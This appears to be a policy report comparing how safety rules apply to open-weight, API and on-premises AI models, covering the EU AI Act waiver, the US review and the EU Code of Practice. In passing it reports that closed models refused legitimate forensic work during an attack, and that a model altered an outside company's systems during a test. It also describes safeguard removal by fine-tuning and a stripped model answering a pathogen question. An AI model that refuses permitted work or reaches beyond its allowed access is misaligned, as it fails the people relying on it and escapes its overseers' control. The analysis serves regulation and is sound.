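# Outcome-based safety standards for open-weight, API and on-premises AI models

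## How release methods and types of safety rule differ

How AI developers release a model determines which safety measures they can still apply once people are using it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and cut off users, while a company that publishes the model for anyone to download can do neither. One proposed way to regulate both is an outcome-based safety standard, which sets the level of risk a developer must achieve and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. The main question is whether one level of risk can bind every developer when the controls available to them differ.

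This report covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. What a model has learned is stored in its weights (also called parameters), a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing.

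Downloadable models now come close to the strongest closed ones in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that they trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### Three release methods and the controls they leave

An API model runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it over a network through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model requests. An on-premises model runs on a customer's own hardware under contract, and its developer does not release the weights publicly. A hospital might want one so that patient records never leave the building. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models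 open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the term often overstates how much the developer has shared, since many releases leave out the training data or the full code.

The table shows what the developer still controls under each release method. Refusal training, in the second row, teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

| Control | API model | On-premises model | Open-weight model |
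|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data choices | Full control before release | Full control before delivery | Full control before release |
| Refusal training | Provider can add to it at any time | In place at delivery; a customer with access to the weights can remove it | In place at release; users can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Run on the provider's servers | Supplier can include them; customer operates them | Developer can publish them; users can leave them out |
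| User vetting | Provider can check users and refuse them | Supplier vets the customer; customer vets its own staff | None by the developer after publication |
| Monitoring | Provider can see prompts and answers | Whatever the contract and the network connection allow | None on users' own machines |
| Updates and withdrawal | Provider can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once | Contract can require it; customer has to carry it out | Users may ignore updates; copies stay in circulation |

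Only the first row is the same in every column. This makes training data unusually important to open-weight developers, because a user cannot restore a capability that the model never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) rates filtering hazardous material out of training data as one of the most durable defences available. However, a user can still give the model the missing information during use, for instance through a search tool, and the model may then reason well with it.

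Refusal training appears equally effective across release methods on release day, but its effectiveness soon differs between them. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. An attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model can be prompted to write them.

The lower rows all fail for open-weight models because the developer no longer controls users' access to the model. Tse and colleagues reached this conclusion by adapting an earlier framework that often assumed the developer kept control of deployment. Its measures for models of intermediate risk were identity checks on users, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs, all of which need an interface the developer controls. Under structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane,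 the developer offers a model's capabilities through such an interface, where it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

An API provider has less control over how its model is used than the table suggests. It can see prompts but often sees little of what people do with the answers, and some providers sell fine-tuning services that let customers override the safety training. An on-premises supplier's control varies widely. A supplier has nearly as much control as an API provider if its contract allows inspections and its software reports back over a live connection. When the customer's site has no outside connection, the supplier may have little to rely on beyond the customer's promises, though it does know who the customer is.

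Developers also use arrangements that fall between these methods. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access running from fully closed to fully open, and on-premises supply is not among them. Three intermediate forms come up often:

- In a gated download, the developer approves people before they can download the weights, whereas *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the usual sense of "open-source" for downloads without such a gate.
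- In hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the provider's servers, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as a possible trial run before open release, since the developer can watch what people try to turn the model into.
- In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, as the Chinese company Z.AI did in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners first, then to a wider group and API users, and only then out as published weights.

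### Prescriptive, outcome and process rules

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes rules that prescribe conduct, rules that specify results and rules that require firms to manage their own risks. Regulators can use any of the three to impose the same duty, such as the duty to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

A prescriptive rule specifies the practice a developer must follow. For example, it might require the developer to run a classifier over every prompt and block requests for help with dangerous pathogens. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether the classifier is running and what it blocks.

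An outcome standard sets a level of risk and leaves the method open. For this duty, it could require that the model, including any altered version users could make from it, give a person without specialist training no meaningfully better chance of producing a biological weapon than they had before its release. This limits marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "meaningfully better". An API provider might try to meet the standard with its classifier and account bans, an on-premises supplier by choosing its customers carefully, and an open-weight developer by keeping the relevant biology out of the training data.

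A process rule requires a developer to assess and manage risk by a documented procedure. The developer would have to list the ways its model could help with such a weapon, test for each, choose safeguards, record its reasons and repeat the process when the model changes. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) support this type of rule, which they call management-based regulation. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for a regulator to fix the right conduct in advance, so the law should make firms keep looking for problems themselves. They point to falls in pollution and foodborne illness under similar planning laws, but warn that good results are never guaranteed. A process rule can apply to any release method, but it does not set a limit on risk, so two developers could follow the same procedure faithfully and release models that differ considerably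 in how dangerous they are.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Principles to Rules* that some writers treat "outcome-based", "goal-based" and "management-based" as near-synonyms, while others insist on the differences. They instead contrast specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with high-level principles, such as an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. An outcome standard can be specific or high-level. "Models should be safe" and "the annual probability of a given harm must stay below a stated figure" both name outcomes, but the first gives a developer very little guidance, and the second works only if someone can measure that probability. Actual laws mix all these forms.

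### Why a developer cannot monitor a model it has published

A prescriptive rule might require providers to monitor user prompts. Every prompt to an API model reaches the provider's servers before the model answers it, so the provider can keep a copy, run a classifier over it, withhold the answer and suspend the account.

Users run open-weight models on machines they control or rent, and no data goes back to the developer. The developer could bundle monitoring software with the weights, but the weights also run in other software, so a user who wanted to avoid detection would leave the monitor out. The developer could also require reporting in the licence, but it would have no means of detecting breaches. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted even though the licence prohibited military use.

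Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) assigns each safeguard for open models to whoever can carry it out. It accepts that monitoring may be infeasible where people run a model on their own devices. A company that hosts an open-weight model online can monitor how its customers use it, and the original developer can follow public forums for reports of misuse. Both are worth doing, but neither satisfies a rule that requires the developer to monitor user prompts. The developer can comply with that rule only by not publishing the weights, so the rule is in effect a ban on open-weight release.

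An on-premises supplier is less constrained. It can pass the duty to its customer by contract and ask for the logs, but a customer that chose on-premises supply to keep its data private may well refuse.

Many prescriptive rules avoid this problem. For example, rules that require developers to remove certain categories of document from the training data, or to test the model for certain abilities before release, apply equally to all three release methods. The problem arises with rules about the period after release, when API providers have most of their controls and open-weight developers have almost none.

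### The case for and against outcome standards

People who favour outcome standards worry that rules about practices favour one business model. If the rules mostly require filters, account checks and monitoring, API providers can comply and open-weight developers cannot, however safe their models are. The harm would not be only commercial. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight systems with greater transparency, more widespread adversarial testing and less concentrated markets, while noting that they also pose distinct risks. The issue is current in the European Union, whose Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both open-weight and closed models.

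Schuett and colleagues argue more generally that a regulator can set a principle before anyone knows which conduct would satisfy it. Developers, who are more likely to have the expertise, must then work that out. They also gain a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a fixed list would encourage them to tick boxes. This matters particularly for open-weight models, because protections that survive tampering are still immature. A list of today's established practices will therefore inevitably include many measures that only an API provider can take.

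The opposing worry is that outcome standards let weak safeguards pass as equal to strong ones. Suppose an API model and an open-weight model each refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a test. To misuse the API model, an attacker has to get past the refusal training and the filters before the provider notices and closes the account. An attacker with the open weights faces only the refusal training and can make unlimited attempts without being monitored. One success may also be enough to let others misuse the model because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models already fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

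The two models in this example have the same test score but different residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, allowing for their failure or removal. An outcome standard has to set its limit on residual risk, or the worry is fully justified. An equivalence claim, a developer's argument that its own measures provide at least as much safety as the listed measures or a reference model would, also has to be based on residual risk. Refusal scores from an unmodified model do little to support such a claim if people will soon be able to retrain the model. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion that open models should face a higher bar in pre-release evaluation, since fewer remedies exist afterwards. This is compatible with a single standard, because the permitted risk stays the same while the developer with fewer controls has to prove more before release.

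API models do not automatically carry less residual risk than open-weight models. Users find prompts that defeat filters, and thieves may copy the weights and run the model without the provider's server-side controls. An assessment that allows for safeguards failing on open-weight models must also allow for them failing on API models.

A harder problem is whether anyone can measure residual risk well enough. Coglianese and Crum are sceptical of performance limits for general-purpose AI because its harmful outputs are so numerous, hard to define and difficult for an outsider to monitor. They have no such objection to testing an AI-assisted brake, which performs a single function. A limit on help with biological weapons falls between these cases. It concerns one kind of harm, which removes much of the variety they object to, but nobody can run the decisive experiment, so regulators must infer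 the risk from substitute tests. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) goes further and warns that performance-based rules for AI could end in catastrophe. Part of that warning rests on the assumption that such rules are lenient, but a regulator can set the limit as low as it likes. The review's complaint about the lack of accepted benchmarks is stronger, because even a strict limit has little effect if nobody can check whether a model meets it.

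Schuett and colleagues concede that principles are usually harder to verify and more expensive to enforce than specific rules, and that they can leave gaps in accountability. They still recommend starting with principles for the most advanced models, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Their advice partly assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If that assumption is wrong, they write, an approach that relies more on rules might be preferable.

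## Checking whether an open-source exemption applies

A limit on risk binds a developer only if the law covers its model, so the first legal question is whether the model is exempt. As of 2026, the European Union exempts open-source developers from some paperwork but not from any duty to control risk, while in the United States a voluntary government review of new models reportedly excludes all open-weight models.

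### What the EU's AI Act waives

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which has the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found
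- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 54 adds a duty for providers based outside the EU, which have to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 53(2) removes both documentation duties for a model with a free and open-source licence and public weights, and Article 54(6) removes the duty to appoint a representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 104*), this is because releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer respected copyright.

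The waiver does not apply to systemic-risk models, which are broadly the most advanced ones. Lawmakers did not think openness alone justified exempting them. This fits the waiver's purpose, because outsiders can study published weights, which partly makes up for missing documentation but does not prevent misuse.

Only systemic-risk models carry the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the waiver never affects those duties.

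| Model | Documentation and EU representative | Copyright policy and training summary | Duties on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight with a qualifying licence, no systemic risk | Waived | Required | None |
| Open-weight with any other licence, no systemic risk | Required | Required | None |
| API or on-premises, no systemic risk | Required | Required | None |
| Systemic-risk model, any release method | Required | Required | Required |

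(Only providers from outside the EU need a representative.)

The waiver covers the technical documentation, which includes test results, so regulators cannot count on those results being ready for an exempt model. They can still question the developer, and they can download the weights and run their own tests.

### Which models cross the thresholds

The EU classifies models mainly by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. However, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even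 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can fall within them even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the two weeks can begin before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

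A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission classifies models by capability and holds that a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. The safeguards count later, when the provider shows how it is managing those risks.

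Training-data filtering is one of the few durable safeguards available to an open-weight developer, but it is hard to classify because it works by removing a capability. The Commission does ask for details of data curation when a provider contests the presumption. However, the model's overall capabilities are compared with those of the most advanced models, so a model with little knowledge of dangerous pathogens but excellent performance on everything else would probably stay in the systemic-risk class.

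The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. This matters particularly for open-weight models because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger "parent" model. Under the Commission's counting rules, the developer must include the compute it spends on generating private training data, but not the compute that went into training the parent. A distilled model could therefore come close to its parent's abilities, stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and keep the waiver until the Commission designates it.

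### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so the law also has to define when the modifier becomes responsible for the altered copy. The Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, so a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

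Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it for another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The added compute is more than a third of the original, so the company becomes a provider. The original compute also counts towards the new model's total, which is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This puts the new model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the company cannot use the exemption, however open its licence is.

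The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third mark at present. Removing safeguards takes only a little fine-tuning, which is far below that mark. By the compute indicator, then, someone who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it is not a provider. But the one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards changed the systemic risk significantly.

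The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effect of smaller ones. If so, the developer of an open-weight systemic-risk model has to account for people removing its safeguards when it assesses the risk.

### Licence, payment and publication conditions

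Publishing the weights is not enough to earn the waiver. The licence has to let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if any of these rights is missing the provider owes the full documentation. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- an extra licence for companies whose user numbers pass a certain level
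- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Two of the Commission's allowances matter for safety. A developer may verify the identity of people who download the model, so some gated downloads can qualify, provided that the developer does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and objective. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement elsewhere in the guidelines that the only restrictions on use should concern attribution and sharing terms. A developer that wants to ban, say, all military use therefore cannot be certain that it will keep the exemption.

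The developer also must not charge for the model. The Commission interprets charging broadly to include making people buy support to get access, offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements and, in most cases, collecting personal data in return for access. A company can still sell optional services, such as a premium version or technical support, as long as the free version remains fully usable.

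Finally, the developer has to publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. It does not have to publish the training data.

An on-premises model normally fails these tests because its weights are not public. The rules still apply to a private deal, because the Commission treats copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market.

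The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, appears to have left these conditions unchanged. The Commission's official text marks the passages that the package changed, and the waiver in Article 53(2) is not marked. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists eight changes it considers priorities, and none concerns the open-source waiver, the compute thresholds or the rule on modifiers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a more generous reading takes a risk.

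### The US review that leaves out open weights

The American exemption is simpler and goes much further. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary review giving the government up to 30 days with a new model before its public release. Classified tests on cyber attack and defence determine which models qualify.

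*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House declared its AI testing framework final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. Public knowledge of the framework's scope therefore comes mostly from unnamed people. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three of them as saying that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models.

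Accounts differ on whether the exemption covers all open-weight models or only American ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, both refer to models made by US companies. The difference may not matter much, because Xinhua describes the review as limited to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, which would leave out Chinese open-weight models as well. An American on-premises model is closed in this sense, so it would presumably fall within the review.

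The exclusion may be temporary. 高 reports that presidential advisers told companies the government would not test open-weight models for now. 新华网 adds that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities increase sharply.

The exclusion has no obvious safety benefit. If the review covers only models with the strongest cyber abilities, the exclusion affects only open-weight models that would otherwise be reviewed. The government has the most reason to test these models, because nobody can recall them once the weights are released.

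Its defenders could reply that no such model exists yet. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that open models lack the advanced capabilities of the top American ones. The AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities supports this, but that gap is short. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, notes that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, third among all model families on several composite benchmarks.

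MacCarthy (2026) objects in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that publishing weights is a business decision and should not change what a developer has to do about risk. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems and altered them during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported terms, this would exempt 1.2 from the review, although Meta would have less control over it than over 1.1.

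The review's secrecy has drawn criticism too. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it uses to evaluate models, and called for public rules set by Congress. Participation may also not be fully optional. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who calls the arrangement a soft compliance system, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. If Ji is right, the exclusion spares open-weight developers a real burden that their closed competitors face.

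### State laws and federal bills

State legislators have instead set the scope of their laws by the size of the model and its developer. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has no open-source exemption. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers open-weight release. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also depends on size rather than licence.

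高 reports that Congress had not settled the matter by August 2026, when the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, was still a proposal. The AI developer Anthropic wants the government to have power to block deployment of high-risk models. That power is fully effective against an open-weight model only before the weights are published. A law that let officials act only after release would in practice protect the public from API models far better than from open-weight ones, even if it did not mention licences.

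### Whether openness justifies an exemption

Supporters of exemptions argue that the public can already inspect open models. This is a fair reason to waive some documentation, since outsiders can run the model, repeat its developer's tests and examine its internal workings, which an API rarely allows. But the argument doesn't support waiving a safety review, because public inspection starts only when the weights are released, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone then finds a dangerous ability.

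The argument from competition is better supported. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open models, arguing that these would leave the market to a few closed companies and weaken cyber defence. One case supports their point about cyber defence. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* recounts that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said it used an open Chinese model to help contain an attack on its systems because leading American closed models could not distinguish it from the attacker and refused to process the forensic data.

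Such benefits are a strong argument against banning open weights or adopting rules that only an API provider could follow, but a much weaker one against testing. MacCarthy accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea and still wants the government to review them. A wait of up to 30 days would be a small burden for a large developer, although fixing any problems found in testing might be a much larger one.

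An open licence is a bad way to identify the small developers who need protection from heavy compliance costs. Large companies publish weights too, including Meta and the Alibaba-backed Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A start-up that sells API access to a modest model gets no help from an open-source exemption. Thresholds for compute or revenue identify small developers more directly.

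This supports the objection that an exemption depends on a model's licence rather than its risk. If a developer released identical weights under both a permissive licence and a research-only licence, an attacker could do the same damage with either copy, but only the permissive release would qualify for the EU's waiver. This mismatch does little harm in the EU, because the waiver covers only documentation and does not apply to systemic-risk models. The objection applies fully to the American review, where the exemption covers the safety testing itself.

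Some opponents of review say that testing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed about making poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered, though the answer may not have worked. MacCarthy responds that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. This is only partly convincing, since a provider that hosts the fine-tuning can watch for abuse and stop it. A better response is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves before testing. They would then learn before publication whether the model is dangerous without them, and if it isn't, it matters little that users can remove them.

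The last dispute is over enforcement. The reporter Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. Enforcement there would keep a banned model away from ordinary businesses, but a skilled attacker needs only one copy. With an American developer, the government can largely avoid this problem by finishing its review before the weights are public. It can't do this with a developer in China, so MacCarthy wants the US to make safety review a condition of access to its market and to seek China's cooperation.

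## Which EU measures a developer may replace

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, contains most of the detail on how to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used another method. In a sense, a developer can replace the whole Chapter by not signing it, but the developer must still meet its duties under the Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI, but not Meta or Moonshot.

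The table shows which parts of each signatory commitment the Chapter fixes and which it leaves open. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Framework is a company's written account of how it manages systemic risk, and the Model Report is the company's argument to the AI Office that a particular model's risks are acceptable.

| Commitment | Fixed | Left to the developer |
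|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write it, follow it and reassess it at least every 12 months | The processes and safeguards in it |
| 2. Risk identification | Cover four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attack and harmful manipulation | Which further risks to add, and how many scenarios to develop |
| 3. Risk analysis | Run state-of-the-art tests, estimate probability and severity, monitor after release | Test methods, form of the estimate, monitoring methods |
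| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria, allow a safety margin, proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Where to set the criteria, with reasons |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make them robust enough to keep risk acceptable | Which safeguards to use |
| 6. Security mitigations | Achieve 25 listed objectives | How to achieve each one |
| 7. Model Report | Contents and deadlines | Very little, though small firms may give less detail |
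| 8. Responsibility for risk | Assign four roles | How to divide them within the company |
| 9. Serious incidents | Contents and deadlines of reports | How to find out about incidents |
| 10. Records | Keep documentation for at least ten years | Where to keep some of it |

### Recital (f) on equal outcomes

Recital (f), in the Chapter's preamble, appears to permit developers generally to substitute one measure for another. It concerns developers who can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient alternative means. Signatories agree that such innovations should count as advances in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption.

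A developer that makes a successful equivalence claim earns recognition under recital (f), but it must still carry out every measure. For example, a company convinced that its own testers are better than any outside laboratory can't cite the recital to skip external evaluation, because that duty has its own exceptions and superior in-house testing isn't one of them.

Recital (f) is useful for interpreting loosely worded measures, but it doesn't help with a fixed requirement such as a five-day deadline. Many of the loosely worded measures call for "appropriate" steps, which the glossary defines to include innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. If a new safeguard works at least as well as the usual one, recital (f) supports the argument that it is appropriate. The developer has to record its reasons for relying on the new method and show them to the AI Office on request.

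Read literally, the efficiency condition doesn't allow recognition of an alternative that is just as safe but costs more. The same is true of a similar sentence in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), which appeared among the drafters' working principles and referred to "less burdensome" approaches. An open-weight developer could face this problem if it filters its training data at great expense because it can't filter prompts. In practice this probably doesn't matter, since the definition of "appropriate" doesn't mention cost.

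Recital (a) adds a narrower allowance. Developers will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, but they may use a less advanced one if it can conclusively rule out the risk. This would suit a model that is clearly very poor at a dangerous task, but probably not one that is nearly capable of it.

### Safety mitigations that fit the release method

Measure 5.1 gives open-weight developers most of the flexibility they need. It requires appropriate safety mitigations, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", and lists eight examples, including training-data filtering, refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access. None of the examples is compulsory, so an open-weight developer can leave out the prompt filters that an API provider can rely on.

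However, the mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This requirement is compulsory because the word "including" introduces it, and the glossary defines that word as marking a minimum. The measure names jailbreaking (writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and fine-tuning attacks as two kinds of adversarial pressure.

Measure 5.1 is harder for an open-weight developer to meet than it first appears. Refusal training will do little to satisfy it, because users can easily fine-tune that training away. An API provider that doesn't sell fine-tuning mainly has to protect against jailbreaks. What an on-premises supplier has to protect against depends largely on whether the customer's staff can access the weights. The measure lets developers use different safeguards but holds those with fewer available to the same standard.

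Under Appendix 3.3, the more a developer relies on a particular safeguard to show that risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. If it argues that the model never learned the relevant biology, it can put less effort into testing refusals, but it has to investigate seriously whether users could add that knowledge.

A developer can also give up this flexibility by accident. Measure 1.2 requires it to implement whatever it has written in its own Framework, and many safeguards that companies describe in such documents are designed for models served through an API. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wrote a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. For models that could significantly help non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons, the template calls for identity checks, monitoring, bans on malicious users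 and filters on inputs and outputs, and it rules out releasing the weights. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these risk levels or safeguards, and nothing in the Chapter forbids open-weight release as such. But a developer that copied the template could not release the weights of such a model until it revised its Framework.

### Security objectives with replaceable defaults

Commitment 6, which covers model theft and unauthorised access, has the clearest procedure for substitution. The developer first sets a Security Goal, in which it names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups with the resources of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 4 then pairs 25 objectives with default measures. For example, the default for preventing unauthorised access to the weights in storage and transit is strong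 encryption with the keys held on a dedicated security chip.

Under Measure 6.2, a developer can depart from a default if its alternative achieves the same objective, but it must explain how in the Model Report. This claim of equivalence is easier to judge than one about a whole model because each objective is narrow. For example, an expert can examine a proposed encryption system without estimating the probability of a pandemic.

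Some objectives give developers more choice of measures than others. A company could use many methods to prevent staff from copying weights to unmanaged devices. For awareness of insider threats, the default measure is staff training, and it is hard to imagine an alternative that isn't also a form of training.

These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. An open-weight developer therefore has to protect its model only before release, which still matters if it gives the model to vetted testers first. The duties are hardest on on-premises suppliers. A copy in a customer's building is not publicly available, so the duties appear to continue at a site that the supplier doesn't run. The default measures include regular inspections for unauthorised people and a register of every device that stores the weights. A supplier could propose that the customer's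 security staff do the inspections under contract and report back, but it would have to show that this protects the weights as well as its own inspections would.

### Why a stronger download removes the security duty

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The Chapter gives no reason, but the obvious one is that the marginal risk from theft is low, because a thief gains little by stealing weights that are worse than free ones.

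The exemption may now be very broad. If the open-weight Kimi K3 ranks as highly as AKE reported, most other companies' models are weaker than one anyone can download for free. But the Chapter doesn't specify which capabilities count. A model could be weaker than Kimi K3 on average but better at virology, so its weights would still be worth stealing. Signatories accept that every measure should be read in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so the sounder interpretation is that an exempt model must also be weaker in each dangerous capability.

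Even on that interpretation, the exemption is slightly too broad. Commitment 6 also covers checks for tampering with the training data, and the existence of a better model elsewhere does not prevent sabotage of this one.

The security exemption does not extend to safety mitigations, because Commitment 5 contains no such clause, and the reasoning behind the exemption wouldn't support one. When a stronger model is free, stealing a weaker one may be pointless, but an amateur may still misuse the weaker one through a hosted chatbot, because running Kimi K3 takes far more memory than a home computer has. The chatbot's provider should make that misuse harder where it can.

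The AI Office has also discouraged developers from using their rivals' conduct as an excuse. In July 2026, it told signatories that "marginal-risk" clauses are only for exceptional circumstances, as the civil-society project CADE reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). These clauses address what a company may do when competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems.

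### The presumption about who manages risk

Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. It also describes one way to assign them, in which a board committee oversees, research or product heads manage the risk, a chief risk officer with no product duties supports and monitors, and someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance.

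A developer that follows this description, to the extent appropriate to its risks, is presumed to comply. A developer can organise itself differently, but must then persuade the AI Office that it properly covers the four responsibilities. Under the third draft of the Code, a developer could also be presumed to comply if it followed certain international risk-management standards, such as ISO 31000, but the final version does not include that option.

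None of this depends on the release method, and a company with an exemplary management structure could still have a dangerous model. The measure has also been hard to interpret. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, identifies it as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and provides a detailed checklist.

### Comparing a model with a safe reference model

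Appendix 2 lets a developer skip some work by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than an already accepted one. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. An existing model can serve as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Chapter was published, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and given the AI Office a Model Report.
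2. The company making the comparison has sufficient knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
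2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of both general ability and the relevant dangerous ability. Small increases are allowed if they don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

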